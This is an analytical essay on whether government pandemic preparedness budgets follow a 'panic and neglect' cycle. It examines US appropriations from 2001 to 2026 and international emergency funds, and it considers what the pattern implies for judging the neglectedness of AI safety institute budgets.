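# Panic-and-neglect cycles in pandemic preparedness funding and what they imply for AI safety budgets

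## The claim, and the budget terms needed to judge it

"Panic and neglect" is the usual name in global health for a pattern in which governments spend heavily on infectious disease during and just after an outbreak, then let much of the funding lapse once attention fades. The lapse does the most harm when it affects preparedness funding, which pays for surveillance, stockpiles, laboratories, staff, and vaccine and drug research before an outbreak. Funding for outbreak response is separate, and nobody expects it to be permanent.

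Since 2023 several governments have also paid for AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks they pose. Britain's opened that year as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and changed its name again in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. SSTI, a US non-profit that follows technology policy, noted after the 2025 renaming that the center's agreements with developers are voluntary. A typical project is its evaluation of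 DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, which NIST dates to April 2026.

The claim is that AI safety budgets may rise and then erode, as pandemic budgets are said to do. It matters to governments, and to donors and researchers who compare causes by neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives. People use neglectedness as a sign of marginal value, the good that one more unit of money would do given what others already spend. If a government is likely to withdraw its money in a few years, counting that money in full may make a problem look better funded than it is.

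Writers on AI have already drawn opposite lessons from pandemics. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* treated American pandemic preparedness as a model for AI policy, arguing that officials had learned to spot and respond to sudden threats. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a bleaker lesson from COVID-19. The claim about funding is narrower than either, and budget figures can test much of it.

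### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "panic and neglect" is usually credited to Peter Sands, a former bank chief executive who chaired the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness. The group formed in November 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic, with the World Bank as its secretariat and members from development banks, universities, governments and business. Its May 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, described a world that spends heavily on serious outbreaks and then ends up "neglecting to fund preparedness when the news headlines move on". The World Bank's press release, *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), mentioned the cycle in its subtitle. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus*, a commentary from the first weeks of COVID-19, attributes the phrase to Sands.

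Jim Kim, then the bank's president, had used the same words about seven weeks before the report appeared. Edwards (2017), in *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*, reported a speech in Oxford in which Kim described what happens every time as "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". His recent example was a facility the bank was about to launch, backed by insurers, that would pay out quickly in an outbreak. Fifteen donors had shown interest when Kim first talked about it, but only Japan and Germany remained by the end. Since the bank's own staff supported the working group, Kim and Sands probably drew on the same conversations.

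The group was more concerned about the continuity of funding than its size. It estimated that better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year in countries whose health systems already worked reasonably well. Sands wrote in the preface that such investment is "not a one-off, but an ongoing requirement", and worried about arrangements that wither when donors change their priorities. The group offered the cycle as a diagnosis to accompany its twelve recommendations on financing, but did not measure it.

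A year earlier, political scientists Price-Smith and Porreca (2016) had proposed a related "Fear/Apathy Cycle" in *Fear, Apathy, and the Ebola Crisis (2014-15)*. In this cycle, frightened, often draconian responses to new pathogens alternate with long periods in which policymakers and the public grow complacent. Theirs is a psychological account that covers harsh quarantines and the scapegoating of foreigners as well as budgets, whereas panic and neglect is mainly about money.

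Price-Smith and Porreca illustrated the cycle by counting publications between 1995 and 2015. A database of the world's print media held 19 articles on Ebola from before February 2014 and 972 from after the West African outbreak began. For SARS, the coronavirus that spread from China in 2002–03, the count fell from 801 articles in 2003 and 2004 combined to 11 in 2005. Academic publications followed a similar pattern, with a longer lag. These counts measure attention, and Price-Smith and Porreca acknowledged that they could not assume the same effect in political decisions. They left that question to others, but predicted that funding for disease surveillance staff at the World Health Organization would fall as Ebola receded. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Ashley Fox, a scholar of health policy, revived the idea and asked whether a disaster on that scale would break the cycle.

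Later writers have used "panic and neglect" for both stronger and weaker claims. Yong (2022), in *America Is Zooming Through the Pandemic Panic-Neglect Cycle*, made the strong claim that budgets shrink, memories fade, and the world "ends up where it started". *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025), an article in a regional Lancet journal, makes the weaker claim that governments withdraw resources once the immediate threat subsides. The two claims differ in what they imply about the floor, the level at which funding settles after a surge has eroded. Yong's version requires the floor to be about where funding stood before the crisis. The weaker version is compatible with a floor well above that, and so with a world that becomes somewhat better prepared after each outbreak, though never by as much as was promised.

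### How governments provide money and take it back

People who disagree about whether preparedness funding has "collapsed" are usually counting different money. Baseline funding is the money a programme receives through the ordinary annual budget, such as the preparedness grants that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) makes each year to state and local health departments. An emergency supplemental is a one-off appropriation that a legislature passes outside that budget in response to a crisis, as Congress did in March 2020 with the first of its COVID-19 spending laws.

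If emergency money and baseline funding are counted together, almost any crisis produces a spike followed by a steep fall, whatever happens to the baseline. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, writing in Think Global Health, described the huge rise in health spending during COVID-19 as largely emergency money, so a later fall partly reflects the end of the emergency. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) puts the losses of American states and localities since January 2025 at an estimated $11.4 billion, but that figure is for pandemic response funds. It is unclear how much of that money had been paying for preparedness, because health departments do use emergency money to hire staff and equip laboratories that they would like to keep.

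In the United States a programme normally depends on two kinds of law. An authorisation permits the programme and suggests how much it should receive. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, for instance, created the federal agency that pays to develop emergency vaccines and drugs. An appropriation provides the money, so the annual spending law for the health department sets how much that agency gets. Congress can authorise a sum and appropriate far less, and it can keep funding a programme whose authorisation has expired. A programme may also exist without either. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a member of the US AI Safety Institute's staff, on loan from Stanford, recalled that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute and that it had to get by on small spare sums from the Commerce Department's budget. Such a body has no budget line of its own for Congress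 to cut or for anyone to defend.

The American fiscal year begins on 1 October, and Congress often has not passed a budget by then. It instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's rate and generally forbids them to start anything new. In March 2025 Congress passed one to cover the remaining six months of the fiscal year. Continuing resolutions make any budget series harder to interpret, because flat funding may mean that Congress chose to protect a programme or only that it made no decision. In either case, inflation reduces what the money buys. Old programmes tend to fare better under these stopgaps than young ones that are still waiting for their first proper budget.

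A rescission cancels money that a legislature has appropriated but an agency has not yet spent. The law that settled the debt-ceiling dispute of June 2023 included a large rescission of COVID-19 funds. *Panic and neglect*, a newsletter post about a budget deal that removed COVID-19 money, describes contracts and whole programmes ending within days. Officials can also reduce a fund without a rescission, by moving its money to the next emergency. Yong told Science Friday that this happened to much of the Ebola money when Zika appeared.

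In Britain, the Treasury holds a spending review every few years and gives each department a multi-year settlement. The June 2025 review, for example, set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29. Parliament still votes on the money every year, but a government with a majority rarely loses that vote, so a British public body avoids most of the yearly bargaining that an American one goes through. This protection is limited because the settlement goes to the department, which can shift money among the bodies it sponsors, and because a new government can reopen the settlement.

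None of these terms captures refocusing, which is when an organization changes what it works on but its budget stays the same. If a laboratory stops tracking influenza and takes up other work at the same cost, a chart of its spending won't show the change.

### The argument in four premises

With the vocabulary in place, the claim about AI safety and its consequence for comparing causes can be set out as an argument.

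1. Preparedness funding erodes after crises.
2. The causes of the erosion are general, and not peculiar to disease.
3. Government AI safety budgets are exposed to those causes.
4. How neglected a problem is depends on the resources it will receive over the period that matters, and not only on this year's.

People judging how neglected a problem is should count fragile spending at less than its face value. Spending is fragile if it has a substantial chance of being cut or redirected for political reasons within that period.

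The first two premises support the third by analogy, but someone who distrusts the analogy could still try to establish the third directly from the history of the institutes. The fourth is independent of the other three and would apply to any cause, including one with no public funding.

Testing the first premise requires budget series that are long enough to show the level before a crisis, the surge and the floor that follows. The series also need to be corrected for inflation and to separate baseline from supplemental money. Domestic budgets and foreign aid need separate treatment, since much of the literature is about aid. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of health spending since 1990, finds a "panic and neglect pattern" in donor funding for preparedness. *Building systems for preparedness*, a 2026 review of research on public health agencies, cites several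 studies in which donor money rises during emergencies and declines afterwards. Neither finding establishes what legislatures do with their own countries' budgets. Reports on the political mood are weaker evidence still, because they describe attention and bear only indirectly on money. For example, Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, found that many world leaders had little appetite for pandemic-proofing three years after COVID-19.

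The evidence relevant to the second premise concerns mechanisms and what happened to spending after other kinds of disaster. Some proposed mechanisms aren't specific to disease. Sands wrote in the working group's preface that "the mark of success is that nothing happens", and in a World Bank post that it is always easier to find money to respond to an outbreak than to prevent one. Both remarks could apply equally to flood prevention. Hickton (2023) has applied the phrase to cybersecurity, and *Pandemic apathy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists misaligned superintelligence and nuclear war among threats that people neglect because they have never happened. Listing such threats together assumes that the causes are general. Testing that assumption would mean checking whether funding lasted in fields where it surged after a shock, and the fields where it lasted are as useful as those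 where it didn't.

Some campaigners suspect that the budget category causes the panic-and-neglect cycle. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, reported that health officials and drug company executives had called on governments to treat preparedness as a national security asset rather than as discretionary health spending. If funding lasts longer when it is classed as defence, the cycle depends partly on how governments classify the problem, and they might class AI safety as either security or discretionary spending.

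Testing the third premise requires records of the institutes' budgets, legal footing and staffing, and of what happened to their missions when governments changed. Near misses also count as evidence, because the premise is about exposure. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the US centre narrowly escaped major cuts in early 2025, during the Department of Government Efficiency's federal cost-cutting drive. The strength of an institute's defenders matters too. A commenter on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* thought that the American pandemic lobby had been well enough connected to get money onto the agenda but too weak to protect it from rival claims. Evidence is needed on whether AI safety has stronger defenders than that.

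The fourth premise is about what neglectedness is supposed to measure, so no budget figure could settle it. Common definitions refer to present resources. EA Forum's *Neglectedness* equates it with the resources "currently allocated" to a problem, and *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* quotes similar wording from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, discusses that definition and two others. On one, a cause is neglected if adding resources would allow more promising projects to go ahead; on the other, it is neglected if you care about it much more than the rest of society does. A cut expected in 2029 is irrelevant by definition if neglectedness means this year's total, but it may matter if neglectedness stands in for what extra money would achieve, since promising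 projects could lose their funding before they are finished. How much it matters would then depend on how likely the cut is, when it is likely to come, and whether the work has to be done before or after it.

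## Pandemic preparedness funding before COVID-19

American budgets are the best place to test whether preparedness funding erodes after crises, because Congress passed emergency funding for most of the outbreaks and scares between 2001 and 2016 and the amounts are public. Sekar and DeBoth (2026) note in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* that large supplemental appropriations, such as those for COVID-19, increased public health capacity in the short term at every level of government. This does not establish whether regular budgets also rose and stayed higher.

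### Three shapes

A budget can return fully to its old level after a crisis, fall part of the way and settle on a higher floor, or decline slowly until it is below where it started. To tell these apart, let B be a programme's annual funding before the crisis, P the highest level after it, and F the level some years later, all after inflation and without supplementals. The share of the increase that the programme has kept is then:

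share kept = (F − B) / (P − B)

Suppose a programme's annual budget was $100 million before an outbreak, rose to $300 million and settled at $150 million. The programme kept $50 million of its $200 million increase, or a quarter. A share near zero means that the budget returned to about its pre-crisis level, a share between zero and one means that it settled above that level, and a negative share means that it fell below it. Budgets for the years in between are needed to distinguish a slow decline from a single deep cut. If the crisis never raised the annual budget, the formula doesn't apply, and one can only compare the final budget with the pre-crisis one.

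The result depends on the year chosen for F. Three to five years is long enough for headlines to fade, but a slow decline in funding may barely show by then. The starting point also matters because a programme's funding can have settled above its level before a 2001 crisis but be in decline when measured from a 2009 one.

### Anthrax, SARS and bird flu

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The following January, President Bush signed a supplemental appropriation that included $2.8 billion for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to spend on bioterrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research office, $940 million of this went to CDC grants for state health departments, $135 million to a new programme of grants for hospitals, and $1.1 billion to the national stockpile of emergency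 drugs, including $512 million for smallpox vaccine. The attacks had stopped by then, leaving little to respond to, and these preparedness items made up over three-quarters of the total.

Most of this funding was still in place four years after the letters. Congress had authorised $50 million for the state grants in 2001, but it provided $939 million in 2003 and $927 million in 2005, even though the administration had asked for a cut that year. Hospital grants rose to $514 million in 2003. The stockpile's budget fell from $1,157 million to $398 million after the big vaccine purchase, then held steady. A White House chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*, puts the department's total at $0.3 billion in 2001 and about $4 billion a year from 2003 to 2005. In 2004 Congress also created Project BioShield, which bought vaccines and drugs with money provided years in advance.

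SARS had little effect on these budgets. The United States had few cases and no deaths, and in April 2003 Congress gave CDC about $16 million to respond to it, a small item in a supplemental appropriation mainly for the Iraq war. The same law added a one-off $100 million for smallpox vaccination to the state grants, so the grants appear to fall by a tenth in 2004, when that addition ended. Price-Smith and Porreca found that press coverage of SARS collapsed after 2004, but SARS had not produced a surge in American preparedness funding.

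The bird flu scare, by contrast, caused a brief spike in funding. The H5N1 virus had infected more than 330 people by late 2007 and killed over half of them, and health officials feared that it would change enough to cause a human pandemic. Congress designated $50 million for pandemic flu at HHS in 2004, $182 million in 2005, $5,683 million in 2006 and $100 million in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). The spike came from two supplemental appropriations, one of $3.8 billion for several departments in December 2005 and one of $2.3 billion in June 2006. Nearly all of the money was for preparedness, since no pandemic had begun, and much of it was for expanding vaccine production and stockpiling antiviral drugs.

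With the supplementals included, funding fell by 98 percent in a year. Without them, the regular appropriations for these four years were $50 million, $99 million, $63 million and $100 million, so the scare barely changed baseline funding. Of the six crises, this is the clearest case of funding returning fully to its earlier level. The fall overstates the loss of preparedness, because some spending, such as building a vaccine factory, doesn't need to be repeated every year. HHS had planned to commit the money over three years, and the Congressional Research Service cautions that sums designated for pandemic flu leave out relevant work such as general disease surveillance.

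By November 2007, two years after the scare peaked, the White House and both houses of Congress had proposed large sums for pandemic flu but had not enacted a regular budget for it. The administration requested $352 million in regular pandemic flu funding for 2007, but Congress passed a year-long continuing resolution with $100 million instead. In spring 2007 Congress put $625 million into a war-spending bill, which Bush vetoed for other reasons, and the version that became law left the money out. The administration had objected to treating bird flu preparedness as emergency spending when its regular budget request for 2008, of $1.19 billion, already covered it. In November Bush vetoed the health spending bill, which would have provided $764 million for HHS's emergency fund alone.

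### H1N1, Ebola and Zika

The H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic began in spring 2009. In June, Congress appropriated about $7.7 billion, of which $5.8 billion was available only if the president declared it was needed. Most of the money was spent on the response, especially on buying and distributing vaccine.

Federal grants for hospital preparedness rose from $362 million in 2009 to $391 million in 2010 (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, 2020). They then fell to about $332 million in 2013 (CDC, *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, 2013) and $228.5 million in 2014 (HHS announcement reposted by DoveMed, *HHS grants bolster health care and public health disaster preparedness*). Five years after the 2009 pandemic began, the grants were 37 percent smaller, even before adjusting for inflation. This is the third shape, a decline below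 the old level, though a single cut in 2014 accounts for much of it.

Sen-Crowe and colleagues also report that CDC's own preparedness and response funding fell from $1,522 million in 2010 to $850 million in 2020, but most of that fall is an accounting change. The government moved the national stockpile out of CDC's budget in 2019 (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020, *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System*). HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019* lists $604 million for the stockpile that year. Adding this to the $858 million that CDC kept gives $1,462 million, which is 4 percent less than in 2010, or about 18 percent less after inflation.

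For Ebola, Congress passed a $5.4 billion supplemental in December 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* (2016) breaks it down by account, which allows a rough division between response and preparedness:

- $909 million was for building up surveillance, laboratories and other defences abroad, through CDC and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). This is 17 percent of the total and the most clearly preparedness.
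- $629 million went to American health departments, hospitals and CDC's domestic preparedness work. It paid for a mixture of training, equipment and handling of suspected cases. Counting it all as preparedness raises the share to 28 percent.
- $532 million was for vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, including defence research. Counting that too raises the share to 38 percent.

Most of the rest was for the response in West Africa, including $1.4 billion in disaster assistance.

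A year after the law passed, agencies had not committed $2.77 billion, about half of the total. CDC still had $525 million of the $597 million it had received for global health security. The slow spending was partly deliberate, since the law gave CDC until September 2019 to use the money, but it left a large unspent balance when Zika spread through the Americas in early 2016. In April the Obama administration announced that it would redirect $589 million to Zika, including $510 million from Ebola funds, although $80 million of this went back into CDC's Ebola work. In September Congress rescinded another $117 million of Ebola money held for foreign aid. The $510 million was under a tenth of the original appropriation and a bit less than a fifth of the uncommitted balance, so Yong's remark that much of the Ebola money went to Zika is slightly overstated.

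Some of the preparedness funding survived. When the global health security money was about to expire, Congress replaced it with annual funding in the 2020 budget. It also added a small amount to the hospital grants to continue Ebola training and treatment programmes. Baseline funding was therefore somewhat higher after Ebola, because legislators moved a temporary programme into the regular budget before its money ran out.

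The Zika outbreak reduced preparedness funding before it brought in any new money. The administration asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, but Congress did not pass its $1.1 billion supplemental until the end of September, after disputes over family planning and offsetting cuts. While it waited, CDC took $44 million from the state preparedness grants, about 7 percent of that year's total. Congress later restored the money, but Farberman and colleagues argue that much of the harm had already happened, because health departments can't easily rehire people they have let go.

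Almost all of the Zika supplemental was for Zika. HHS received $933 million for mosquito control, testing, vaccine development and patient care, and another $175 million went to the State Department and USAID. Baseline preparedness funding rose modestly over the next three years. The state grants grew by $11.5 million in 2018 and $5 million in 2019. Congress also set up a reserve fund for infectious disease emergencies with $50 million in 2019, after two earlier bills for dedicated emergency funding had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security*.

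### The grants to states and hospitals

The longest data series on preparedness funding covers the state and hospital grants that grew after the anthrax letters. The state programme, now called Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP), pays for epidemiologists, laboratory staff and field workers in health departments. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) supports about 360 regional coalitions, each including at least one hospital, a health department, an ambulance service and an emergency management agency.

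The table shows annual funding in millions of dollars. The figures for 2002–05 are appropriations from the Congressional Research Service. Those for 2016 come from HSToday, a homeland security news site, which cites Trust for America's Health, the advocacy group that published Farberman and colleagues' report. The later PHEP figures are calculated from the 2020 level and the preceding increases in that report, and the later HPP figures are from HHS's operating plan. Amounts marked (a) are awards to states and other jurisdictions, which are lower than appropriations. In 2020, for example, $623 million of the $675 million for PHEP went out as grants. Dashes mark years without a comparable national total.

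| Fiscal year | PHEP, nominal | PHEP, 2019 dollars | HPP, nominal | HPP, 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | 1,336 | 135 | 192 |
| 2003 | 1,039 | 1,444 | 514 | 714 |
| 2004 | 934 | 1,264 | 515 | 697 |
| 2005 | 927 | 1,213 | 491 | 643 |
| 2006 | – | – | 450 (a) | 571 |
| 2007 | – | – | 430 (a) | 530 |
| 2008 | – | – | 398 (a) | 473 |
| 2009 | – | – | 362 (a) | 431 |
| 2010 | – | – | 391 (a) | 458 |
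| 2011 | – | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 619 (a) | 689 | 352 (a) | 392 |
| 2013 | 584 (a) | 641 | 332 (a) | 364 |
| 2014 | 612 (a) | 661 | 229 (a) | 247 |
| 2015 | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 651 | 693 | 255 | 272 |
| 2017 | 659 | 687 | – | – |
| 2018 | 670 | 682 | 265 | 269 |
| 2019 | 675 | 675 | 265 | 265 |

The hospital awards for 2006 and 2007 are from *HHS to give states $430 million for hospital preparedness*, and the 2008 figure is from *HHS announces preparedness grants for public health, hospitals*. Both articles are from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Both awards for 2012 are from Infection Control Today's *HHS grants bolster healthcare and public health disaster preparedness*.

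PHEP funding fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, a drop of 28 percent in nominal terms and 49 percent after adjusting for inflation. The US consumer price index averaged 179.9 in 2002 and 255.7 in 2019, so the 2002 amount was worth about $1,336 million in 2019 dollars. A good part of the real cut therefore came from inflation, without any vote to reduce the grants. Farberman and colleagues adjust CDC's total budget with a price index for the whole economy, which has risen more slowly and would make PHEP's real fall a few percentage points smaller.

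The choice of base year can change the result far more than the choice of price index. The biotechnology trade group BIO, summarising a later report by Trust for America's Health, says that since 2002 PHEP has lost half of its value and HPP nearly two-thirds. The PHEP figure agrees with the table, but the HPP figure is correct only if measured from the programme's peak in 2003 and 2004. HPP started in 2002 with $135 million, and its 2019 budget was 38 percent higher in real terms.

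Sources also disagree about when PHEP funding peaked. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* places the peak in 2006 and finds a 40 percent fall since then, while the appropriations peak in 2003. The difference may come from bird flu money that reached the states alongside their ordinary grants. *Public Health Preparedness*, which lists the grants by jurisdiction, shows Alabama's and Alaska's rising in 2006 and falling in 2007, which is consistent with that explanation.

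The formula's result for PHEP depends on the date. A reasonable estimate of B is the $50 million authorised for 2001, or about $72 million in 2019 dollars, although this was a ceiling rather than an appropriation. P is the 2002 level, which excludes the one-off smallpox money. In 2005 PHEP still had 90 percent of its increase, and in 2019 it had 48 percent. HPP didn't exist before the attacks, so its B is zero. In 2008 its funding was about two-thirds of its peak, and in 2019 it was 37 percent.

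Both programmes eventually settled at a higher level of funding than in 2001, but only after more than a decade, most of it spent in slow decline. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* describes a short spike in resilience after one-time disaster funding, then a steady loss of the gains. That pattern fits the hospital grants after 2009, but not the years from 2002 to 2005, when funding was sustained. It also suggests a new spike in each crisis, but these two budgets had only one. H1N1, Ebola and Zika brought billions in supplemental funding but barely changed the annual grants. The two budgets rose sharply once, declined slowly for years and were flat from about 2014, so "cycle" describes them poorly.

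The higher minimum level of funding had practical effects. According to *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*, CDC found that nearly all health departments could mobilise staff in an emergency and distribute vaccines and drugs, which they could not do before 2001. Yong's claim that the world ends up where it started is therefore wrong about these programmes. The weaker version of the panic-and-neglect account is right that funding declined, but misleading about how fast.

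At least one smaller programme lost all its federal funding, fifteen years after it began. HHS created the Metropolitan Medical Response System in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, to help cities plan for weapons of mass destruction. It covered 127 local jurisdictions and has had no federal funding since 2011, according to *Healthcare Preparedness*.

Spending on vaccines and drugs rose while state and hospital grants fell. HHS's operating plan for 2019 included $735 million for Project BioShield, $562 million for the agency that develops emergency vaccines and drugs, and $604 million for the stockpile. The total of $1.9 billion was more than four times the department's entire biodefence budget in 2001, adjusted for inflation. The decline in grants alone therefore gives a misleading picture of American preparedness.

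Nobody in government keeps a full account of preparedness spending that would show whether it followed a cycle of panic and neglect. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that all federal health security programmes would receive $12.9 billion in 2017, almost $800 million less than the year before. Their total covers ten agencies and includes defences against nuclear and chemical attack, and only about a tenth of it was specifically for pandemic flu and emerging diseases. The drop suggests that the decline went beyond the two grants, but one year's change isn't enough to establish a cycle.

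### Two international emergency funds

The West African Ebola epidemic also led to two international funds meant to release money quickly in the next emergency. Both pay mainly for early response, so they count as preparedness only because donors have to fill them beforehand. Neither existed before 2015, so their promised size is a more useful baseline than an earlier budget.

The World Health Organization (WHO) opened its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015 with a target of $100 million. Two years later, while memories of Ebola were still fresh, donors had contributed less than half of that. The fund relies on voluntary contributions and has to be refilled as WHO spends it, so WHO has to ask even donors that paid their pledges in full to give again after the next few outbreaks.

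The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was the insurance scheme that Jim Kim described in Oxford in 2017, after most of the interested donors had dropped out. The World Bank had advertised up to $500 million in cover. Private investors supplied most of it by buying $320 million in bonds and taking on $105 million of risk through derivatives. They stood to lose their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. A smaller cash fund, financed by Germany, was available for outbreaks that didn't qualify.

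Comparing pledges with receipts is less informative for the World Bank's pandemic financing facility, because the investors' money was available and the problem was the conditions for releasing it. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but too few of them died in a second country to trigger the insurance, so only the facility's cash fund paid out. The insurance eventually released about $196 million in spring 2020, well after COVID-19 had spread around the world. The World Bank closed the facility the following year, within four years of its launch, and did not replace it.

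## COVID-19 funding and what remained by 2026

COVID-19 brought the largest surge of pandemic funding in history, so it is the hardest test of whether preparedness money lasts. It is also harder to compare with earlier outbreaks, because most of the losses after those came from Congress giving preparedness a low priority, while from January 2025 a new administration deliberately cancelled some of the COVID-19 funding and gave its reasons.

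### Response money and preparedness money

Congress passed the first COVID-19 supplemental, worth about $8.3 billion, in March 2020, and several far larger laws over the following year. Almost all of their health money was for the response, including tests, vaccines, protective equipment and support for hospitals that had lost revenue. The national stockpile, which had an annual budget of $604 million in 2019, received up to $16 billion from the CARES Act in late March 2020, but officials used the money mostly to buy masks, ventilators and other supplies that hospitals needed immediately.

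The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 did more than the others to prepare for later outbreaks. Its main public health items came to about $73 billion, of which $47.8 billion was for testing, contact tracing and similar measures. About $10 billion was for things that could outlast COVID-19, including $7.66 billion for the public health workforce, $1.75 billion for genomic sequencing and $500 million for disease data systems. That $10 billion was nearly twice the entire Ebola supplemental of 2014, but it made up only about 13 percent of the $73 billion, a lower share than in the Ebola supplemental on any of the three counts given earlier.

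CDC put much of the workforce money, $3 billion, into five-year grants to 107 state, local and territorial health departments, starting in late 2022. Those departments' funding will drop sharply in late 2027 unless Congress replaces the money, as it replaced the Ebola funds for global health security.

Foreign aid favored response over preparedness even more heavily. In 2020 and 2021 donors gave $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19 in low- and middle-income countries and $1.8 billion for preparedness, according to *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. Preparedness received less than 5 percent of the total. An expert panel convened by the G20 group of large economies had recommended an extra $15 billion a year. The study reports preparedness aid as 12.2 percent of that target, but this compares two years of aid with one year's target. Measured against two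 years' target, the share is about 6 percent.

It was still a large increase from a very low base. Members of the same research team, writing in Think Global Health, counted $6.5 billion in preparedness aid between 1990 and 2021, so more than a quarter of it came in 2020 and 2021. Some of the increase might not last, if Ebola is a guide. Earlier research cited in the study found that aid for epidemic preparedness and response rose from $0.18 billion in 2013 to $1.01 billion in 2015, then fell to $0.48 billion in 2017. By the formula used above for American grants, donors kept 36 percent of the increase, although these figures cover response as well as preparedness.

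### Attempts at lasting funding

The Biden administration tried twice to secure long-term preparedness funding on the scale of the crisis. In September 2021 it published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, and hoped to start with at least $15 billion from a large domestic spending bill. The House passed a version of the bill in November with about $10 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness. The bill then failed in the Senate for reasons mostly unrelated to pandemics, and the smaller law that Democrats made from parts of it in August 2022 left out preparedness funding.

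In March 2022, the administration made a second attempt, asking for $81.7 billion for HHS over five years as mandatory funding, which a single law can commit for years ahead without annual votes. Congress did not provide it. The same month, congressional leaders dropped $15.6 billion for the continuing COVID-19 response from the annual spending bill after a dispute about which other funds to cut to pay for it.

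A year later, HHS reduced the request to $20 billion over five years in its 2024 budget. The *FY 2025 President's Request* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that manages the stockpile and the hospital grants, repeated that figure. An administration that favoured preparedness had cut its own request by three-quarters within a year, and Congress didn't fund the smaller amount either.

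Congress also let many provisions of the main preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, expire in September 2023, though it temporarily extended several of them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In March 2024, with a full renewal stalled, Axios (2024) observed that most of the country and much of Congress had moved on from pandemics. Even so, the spending bill it was describing raised funding for two of the main preparedness programmes.

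The main international effort was the Pandemic Fund, which the G20 set up at the World Bank in 2022 to make preparedness grants to low- and middle-income countries. It began with $1.4 billion in pledges, against an estimated annual gap of $10.5 billion in preparedness funding for those countries, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. In 2024 it set out to raise another $2 billion. Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* put the total at $982 million after a pledging event in Brazil, and *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* found the fund still about halfway to its goal in early 2025.

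The Pandemic Fund's governing board reported in *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) that 28 countries and philanthropies had committed nearly $3 billion between the fund's launch and March 2026, and that demand for grants was more than six times the money available. Averaged over three and a half years, those commitments come to about 8 percent of the estimated annual funding gap. The fund was never supposed to fill the gap alone. Its board also counts $6.1 billion from international partners and $4.0 billion from recipient governments towards the projects the fund supports, but some of that spending might have happened without the fund.

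The Pandemic Fund has received steady funding, but far too little for its purpose. Donors committed about as much in the years after its launch as they had at the start, so the fund doesn't fit the usual account of panic and neglect very well.

### The regular American budget

The ordinary budget kept more of its gains than one would expect from the failed requests. The table shows annual appropriations in millions of dollars, excluding COVID-19 supplementals. BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, is the agency within ASPR that pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs. The last column adjusts for the roughly 26 percent rise in consumer prices between 2019 and 2025.

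| Programme | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Real change, 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 562 | 950 | 1,015 | about 1,000 | +43% |
| National stockpile | 604 | 965 | 980 | about 1,000 | +29% |
| Project BioShield | 735 | 820 | 825 | 850 | −11% |
| Hospital preparedness | 265 | – | 305 | – | −9% |
| CDC preparedness account | 858 | – | 938 | – | −13% |

The 2019 figures were given earlier. The BARDA and BioShield figures for 2023 and 2025 come from the *FY2025 Appropriations Request* (2024) and *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), respectively, of the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group that lobbies for this funding. The 2023 stockpile figure is the 2025 level minus the $15 million increase that Axios reported for 2024. The 2026 figures, some of them rounded, are from the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the final bill. The 2025 hospital figure is derived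 from the AHA, the hospitals' trade association, which described a Senate proposal of $309 million for 2026 as a $4 million increase. The total for CDC's preparedness account, most of which goes to states as grants, is from OpenOMB (2025), a site that publishes the White House budget office's spending instructions.

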